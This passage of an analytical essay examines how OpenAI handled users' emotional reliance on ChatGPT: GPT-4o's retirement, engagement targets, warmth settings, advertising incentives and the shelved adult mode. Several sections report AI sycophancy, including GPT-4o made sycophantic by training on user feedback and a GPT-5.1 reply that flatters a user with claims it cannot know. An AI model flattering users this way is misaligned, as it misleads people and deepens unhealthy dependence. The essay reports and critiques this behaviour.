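The third row comes from Thurrott, the fourth from VentureBeat and the last from OpenAI's list of API retirements. Programmers need notice because their products stop working when a model is removed. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day. It had seen the distress of people attached to GPT-4o six months earlier, and there is no obvious reason why they should have had less warning than GPT-5's users.

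**A gradual transition** helps people use the notice they are given to prepare for the change. Do and colleagues checked whether companies offered practical help, such as exported conversations, temporary access to the old version or a farewell. Where companies offered none, the immediate effect on the odds of a post expressing loneliness was worse by a factor of about 1.5. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) wrote in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had yet deliberately designed how a user's relationship with a chatbot should end.

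Paying users got six more months with GPT-4o, but they didn't know this was a kind of transition. VentureBeat reported in November that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. An open-ended reprieve may make a loss harder to accept. According to a forum summary of the MIT study *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, people who think a loss is reversible can become stuck trying to restore the old personality. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back after protests in August, so users had good reason to hope that another removal could be reversed.

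OpenAI would probably have done better to restore GPT-4o in August with a fixed end date six months away. Subscribers would have had the model for no longer than they did anyway, and they would have had time to say goodbye. Restoring it for free users too would have been kinder but riskier, because many more people would have kept using it.

OpenAI also tried to make its new models more like GPT-4o as part of the transition. It wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Making the new models warmer is considerate to those users, but it can encourage the same emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, although OpenAI hasn't linked that result to the added warmth, and it may be a coincidence. Anyone who had become attached to GPT-5.1 instead soon lost that model too. OpenAI withdrew it from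 ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Some users still want permanent access to GPT-4o. In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* described a campaign still active eight months after the model's retirement. One supporter wrote on X that waiting for GPT-4o every day was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Another, who posts as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without its training data or methods. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but too valuable to release.

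If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, users would no longer depend on one company's decisions, and OpenAI would pay nothing to run the model. But OpenAI could not correct faults in the released model or add later safeguards, such as rerouting a suicidal user's message or alerting a trusted contact. Anyone could also retrain the model to be more possessive. People who only want their old companion back would probably accept these risks for themselves, but OpenAI could not take the weights back if the model harmed someone else.

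## Whether the commitments fit OpenAI's engagement goals and adult-content plans

The protests over GPT-4o gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make its later models warmer while it was promising to discourage unhealthy attachment. Its promises about emotional reliance conflict with growth that comes from flattery, but not with growth that comes from, for example, faster answers, which can attract users without making them more attached.

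### Return visits and the push for daily users

In its post of 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It added that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023. The decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

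For most people, return visits are a reasonable measure of usefulness. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT every weekday would presumably stop if the lessons were bad. But a man who has stopped phoning his friends and talks to ChatGPT every night produces a similar record of visits. In his case the metric conflicts with the commitment, because if ChatGPT persuaded him to see a friend on Tuesdays, he might skip ChatGPT that day, and OpenAI's count of daily users would fall slightly.

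In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

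Losing attached users would hardly have affected this goal. If 400 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it on a typical day, a 5% rise would mean 20 million more daily users. OpenAI's estimate of attached users came to about 1.2 million in total, so losing all of them would have raised the number of new daily users needed only from 20 million to 21.2 million.

The greater risk is that OpenAI changes ChatGPT for everyone to attract the 20 million. A more validating personality that makes ordinary users slightly more likely to return can look like a success in the daily count, even if it also deepens the attachment of a much smaller group. OpenAI could check for this by asking a random sample of daily users whether they wish they used ChatGPT less. The man might say yes, though the teacher probably wouldn't.

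In early December Altman raised the alert to "code red". OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to indicate how urgently it needs to improve its products, Quartz explains. The company had also declared a code orange over sycophancy that spring, according to the Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Low, so it gave competition from Google a higher alert level than it had given sycophancy.

Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he also delayed the company's advertising plans. Much of what he wanted, such as a faster and more reliable chatbot that would answer a wider range of questions, had little to do with emotional reliance. His calls for more personalisation and "better use of user signals" are harder to reconcile with the commitments.

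One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily users. This training had also helped make the model sycophantic, which OpenAI blamed in April on too much attention to short-term feedback. By December, Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the training and could now get the benefits. That is possible, because a company can use feedback to learn which answers are wrong or badly written while limiting its effect on tone. But OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it now gives user signals, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done this.

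Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the Journal. The newspaper did not report that these employees were worried about emotional reliance, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored only slightly below its predecessor on OpenAI's emotional-reliance test. This is better evidence that OpenAI rushed the release than that it chose growth over safety.

### Whether warmth can be separated from flattery and reliance

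OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, introduced a default model that was "warmer by default and more conversational". In one of OpenAI's paired examples, a stressed user asked for relaxation tips. GPT-5 went straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 Instant began, "I've got you, Ron", and mentioned everything he had going on lately.

In another pair, a user had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people "probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking answered "no, they didn't", which it could not know, and added that "most folks would crumble a bit" in the user's place. This reply is kind, but it is less accurate than GPT-5's and compares the user favourably with other people without evidence. But it ended with "You're good", while GPT-5 offered to help draft a follow-up note, so the warmer reply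 did less to prolong the conversation.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). The spokesperson said OpenAI can train and test them independently, so it can make ChatGPT friendlier without making it more agreeable or less accurate.

The best experiment on warmth and reliability suggests that making a model warmer without making it less reliable takes deliberate work. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including a version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The data was not meant to teach the models to make mistakes or agree with users, but the warm models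 made more errors than the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, especially when the user was sad or mistaken.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | About 7 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

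To check whether any extra training might damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, so the usual capability tests would not have revealed the problem. Instructing two of the models to be warm, instead of training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

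These results don't refute OpenAI's claim that warmth and false agreement come from different behaviours, because the researchers trained only for warmth and didn't try to keep the models accurate. A company that also penalised false agreement might well get warmth without it. But it can't assume that a friendlier tone leaves the substance unchanged, so OpenAI's ability to test the two separately matters more than its claim.

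People can also tell some of these traits apart. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated high- and low-sycophancy chatbots on three aspects of sycophancy. Ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but only 0.46 for excitement. A chatbot can therefore be excitable without being very sycophantic. Warmth differs somewhat from excitement, though, and may be harder to separate from agreement.

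Even a warm model that never flattered anyone could encourage emotional reliance, since people become attached to honest friends too. The evidence on this is mixed. In OpenAI's trial with MIT, the warmer voice did not make people more dependent than text did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more accepting of them, and another in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more human-like. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to accept an AI's answers when they are unsure. Most of this research concerns trust in information rather than whether people prefer a chatbot to their friends.

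The evidence against agreement is stronger. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships with others and more trusting of the AI. If OpenAI has to choose one trait to limit, it should probably choose agreement. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the model it replaced on OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, but the models differed in more than warmth.

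### Letting users choose the tone

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's personality settings to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. On 19 December it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down makes the tone more neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness, while turning it up makes ChatGPT sound kinder. In OpenAI's example, a request for interview tips gets a reply that begins "You've got this".

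Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, defended this approach in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She argued that no single personality could suit more than 800 million people, because some want blunt answers and others want empathy. But she acknowledged the danger, writing that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would not be a good idea. She described where to draw the line as one of the central debates at OpenAI.

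In Simo's comparison, the warmth control changes the husband's tone but is not supposed to change his opinions. If OpenAI can change the tone alone, the setting is fairly harmless for most people and useful for anyone who finds ChatGPT gushing. However, the people most likely to turn warmth up include those who are already attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can also offer to save a tone that a user asks for. If the user accepts, a request for comfort on one bad evening could set the tone for every chat.

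OpenAI made the default warmer and added the controls. A cooler default with optional warmth would have kept most of the benefit of choice and exposed fewer people to the risk, but the warmer default makes commercial sense because most people never change a default. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* argues that "Friendliness drives engagement and revenue", as it does on social media. Users' demands for GPT-4o's return support this, though those users were a vocal group and OpenAI's 5% target covered all users.

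### What advertising changes

In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). It links OpenAI's later decision to run ads to internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

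Ads matter for emotional reliance because they can make longer conversations more profitable for OpenAI. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same for 100 answers a month as for 1,000, though 1,000 cost OpenAI more to provide. Subscriptions therefore give the company a reason to prevent cancellations but little reason to prolong conversations.

Ads give OpenAI a financial incentive to prolong conversations only if they earn more than the answers cost to produce. As an invented example, suppose an answer costs 0.05 cents and every tenth answer carries an ad that earns 1 cent. A user who gets 100 answers brings in 10 cents and costs 5, a profit of 5 cents, while a user who gets 1,000 brings in a profit of 50 cents. If each ad earned less than half a cent, OpenAI would lose money on every extra answer.

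OpenAI anticipated this criticism in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), where Simo promised that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust above revenue. OpenAI also said that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not show ads to users it believes are under 18. Ads also cannot appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

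The last rule protects users and also removes some of the incentive. If a lonely user spends an hour telling ChatGPT how sad they are, and OpenAI recognises the subject as mental health, the company spends money on that hour and earns nothing from it. But an attached user also talks about dinner, television and holidays, and ads can appear in those conversations. OpenAI chooses ads partly from past chats, and it hasn't said whether a past conversation about loneliness can affect which ad appears under a recipe.

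The promise about time also doesn't cover how often people return, so OpenAI could keep it while pursuing more daily visits, each of which is a new chance to show an ad. If OpenAI published the measures it uses to approve new models or set its managers' goals, outsiders could see whether the promise affects its decisions.

In January OpenAI also described a possible format in which users could ask an ad questions before buying something. People who feel that ChatGPT understands them might also trust a sponsored conversation in the same window, even if it is clearly labeled. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to give to charity. This format could let OpenAI profit directly from users' attachment, which would create a stronger conflict than a banner ad under a list of recipes.

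OpenAI reported in March that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Neither result helps assess reliance, because someone who depends on ChatGPT may trust it more than most. In OpenAI's defence, ads pay for access by people who can't afford a subscription, and anyone on the Free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. But the people who talk to ChatGPT most are among the least likely to do so, because the lower limit would affect them most.

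### The announcement of 14 October 2025

On 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced its well-being council, Altman wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", would relax its restrictions and would allow erotica for verified adults. The reaction to the erotica plan evidently surprised him. In a follow-up quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again*, he called erotica just one example of more freedom for adults, compared the idea to R-rated films and wrote that "we are not the elected moral police of the world".

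OpenAI had debated adult content before. In 2020 the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and sexual conversations on the app were common. Steven Adler recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika started charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Some OpenAI employees thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

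Altman's claim about mental health was partly right. OpenAI had already released its retrained default model, though it hadn't yet published the results. In October Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, called some of GPT-5's recommendations "just truly beautifully done", but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a large improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

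An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Even so, the remaining weaknesses were especially serious for a company about to allow erotic chat, because such chat tends to be long and people may use it compulsively. Altman was more cautious in a public question-and-answer session that month. Asked about the harm to fragile users, he said he expected OpenAI to face similar problems with a model again, according to the Journal article reproduced by Low.

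### What happened to adult mode

OpenAI planned adult mode as text only, with no erotic images, audio or video. It has postponed the launch repeatedly.

| Date | Status of adult mode |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces it for December |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to the first quarter of 2026 |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones it again to work on higher priorities |
| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved it indefinitely |
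| 6 August 2026 | OpenAI describes a safeguard that keeps graphic erotic content from users |
| 6 September 2026 | A Brazilian newspaper reports that there is still no launch date |

According to the Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI's engineers found it hard to make models produce explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were difficult to filter out. Age prediction still made too many mistakes. Some employees doubted that the project served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

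OpenAI confirmed the indefinite hold to the Financial Times, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. This is a better order than in October, when Altman announced the product before the research existed. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results yet.

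The restriction was still in place in August. In the card for its August models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on sexual content in 8.6% of difficult test conversations, up from 3.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI applies an extra safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. This safeguard doesn't mean OpenAI has given up on adult mode, since switching off such a filter for verified adults would be easier than retraining a model. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still described the idea as under study in September. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have launched adult mode or set a launch date.

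### The defence of adult freedom

The case for adult mode begins with adults' right to choose. They may read erotic novels and watch explicit films, and a company that forbids a private written fantasy needs a good reason. One reader who commented on Simo's post described ChatGPT as "the Hobbes to my Calvin" and said that having a digital friend at 3 a.m. had left them with more patience for people. They warned that if careful companies refuse to meet this need, less scrupulous ones will. Evidence can't settle how much weight choice deserves, but it can show whether a person's choice is likely to be free and informed. There is little reason to doubt that most adults who want an erotic story are choosing freely and know what they are choosing.

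Defenders can also point out that most users are unaffected by emotional reliance. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% supports this for ChatGPT as a whole, but not necessarily for adult mode. Suppose 5% of the 800 million weekly users, or 40 million people, used adult mode, and emotionally attached users were five times as likely to use it as users overall. A quarter of the 1.2 million attached users, or 300,000 people, would then make up 0.75% of adult mode's users. That is still a small minority, but it is five times the overall rate, even before counting any effect of erotic chat itself.

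Part of the defence is that better detection permits looser general rules. OpenAI has to restrict everyone unless it can tell which users are vulnerable and protect them specifically. This reasoning is sound, and it answers the complaint that safety rules treat healthy adults as patients.

It depends on how well the detector works among people who use adult mode. OpenAI hasn't published its detectors' error rates, and erotic role-play would probably make attachment harder to recognise, since a line like "You're the only one I want" may be a sign of exclusive attachment in an ordinary chat but routine in a love scene. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the unattached people in the example above, it would flag almost 400,000 of them. Even if it also found all 300,000 attached users, more than half of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI could make the detector stricter, but it would then miss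 more of the attached users, whose protection was supposed to justify the looser rules.

### The criticism of the plan

Critics of adult mode therefore have good grounds for calling detection unproven, though that doesn't mean it fails. OpenAI's models had become better at responding to distress by October 2025, and a company can improve a detector with use. But a company that wants to relax a rule because it has a detector should have to show that the detector works, and OpenAI had published nothing about its accuracy among people having romantic conversations.

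Critics also argue that sexual intimacy deepens attachment, as the council warned in January. This is plausible, since sex often strengthens bonds between people, but there is little direct evidence. Replika's users were distressed when the company restricted erotic chat or charged for it, which shows that many of them were attached but not that the erotica caused the attachment. Lonely people may have sought out the companionship and the sex, and some would surely have become attached to a companion that never flirted.

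A randomised trial could separate these explanations. OpenAI could invite verified adults who want adult mode, give a random half access immediately and the rest after three months, and compare the two groups' dependence and time spent with friends before the second group joins. The trial would have to exclude people at high risk and stop early if the first group did badly. Until someone runs such a trial, there is little support for claiming either that erotic chat causes dependence or that it is harmless.

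OpenAI planned to train its models to discourage exclusive dependence and encourage real-life relationships, and to study the long-term effects, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. This training would conflict with romantic roleplay within a single conversation, because a model that plays a devoted lover convincingly will tend to express exclusive devotion, and repeatedly encouraging the user to see friends would make the character less convincing. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by ending scenes clearly and having the model speak in its ordinary voice between them, but that would make the product less attractive to people who want a lasting partner.

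The charge that OpenAI chose the timing to increase growth has better support, though the evidence is circumstantial. Turley's Code Orange and Altman's announcement came in the same month. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year and planned to launch adult mode in December. Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder.

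OpenAI may have chosen December simply because it expected its age checks to be ready then. That would explain why it could not launch earlier, but not why Altman announced the plan in October, before the company had shown that the checks worked or consulted its new council. Growth was very probably one of the reasons, along with a sincere belief in adult freedom that some OpenAI employees had held since 2020.

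The later delays and the shelving of adult mode don't show whether OpenAI would have chosen caution over commercial interest if erotic chat had promised to be very profitable. By March, some investors thought adult mode would bring in little money and could do a lot of damage to OpenAI's reputation, so caution and commercial interest favoured the same decision.
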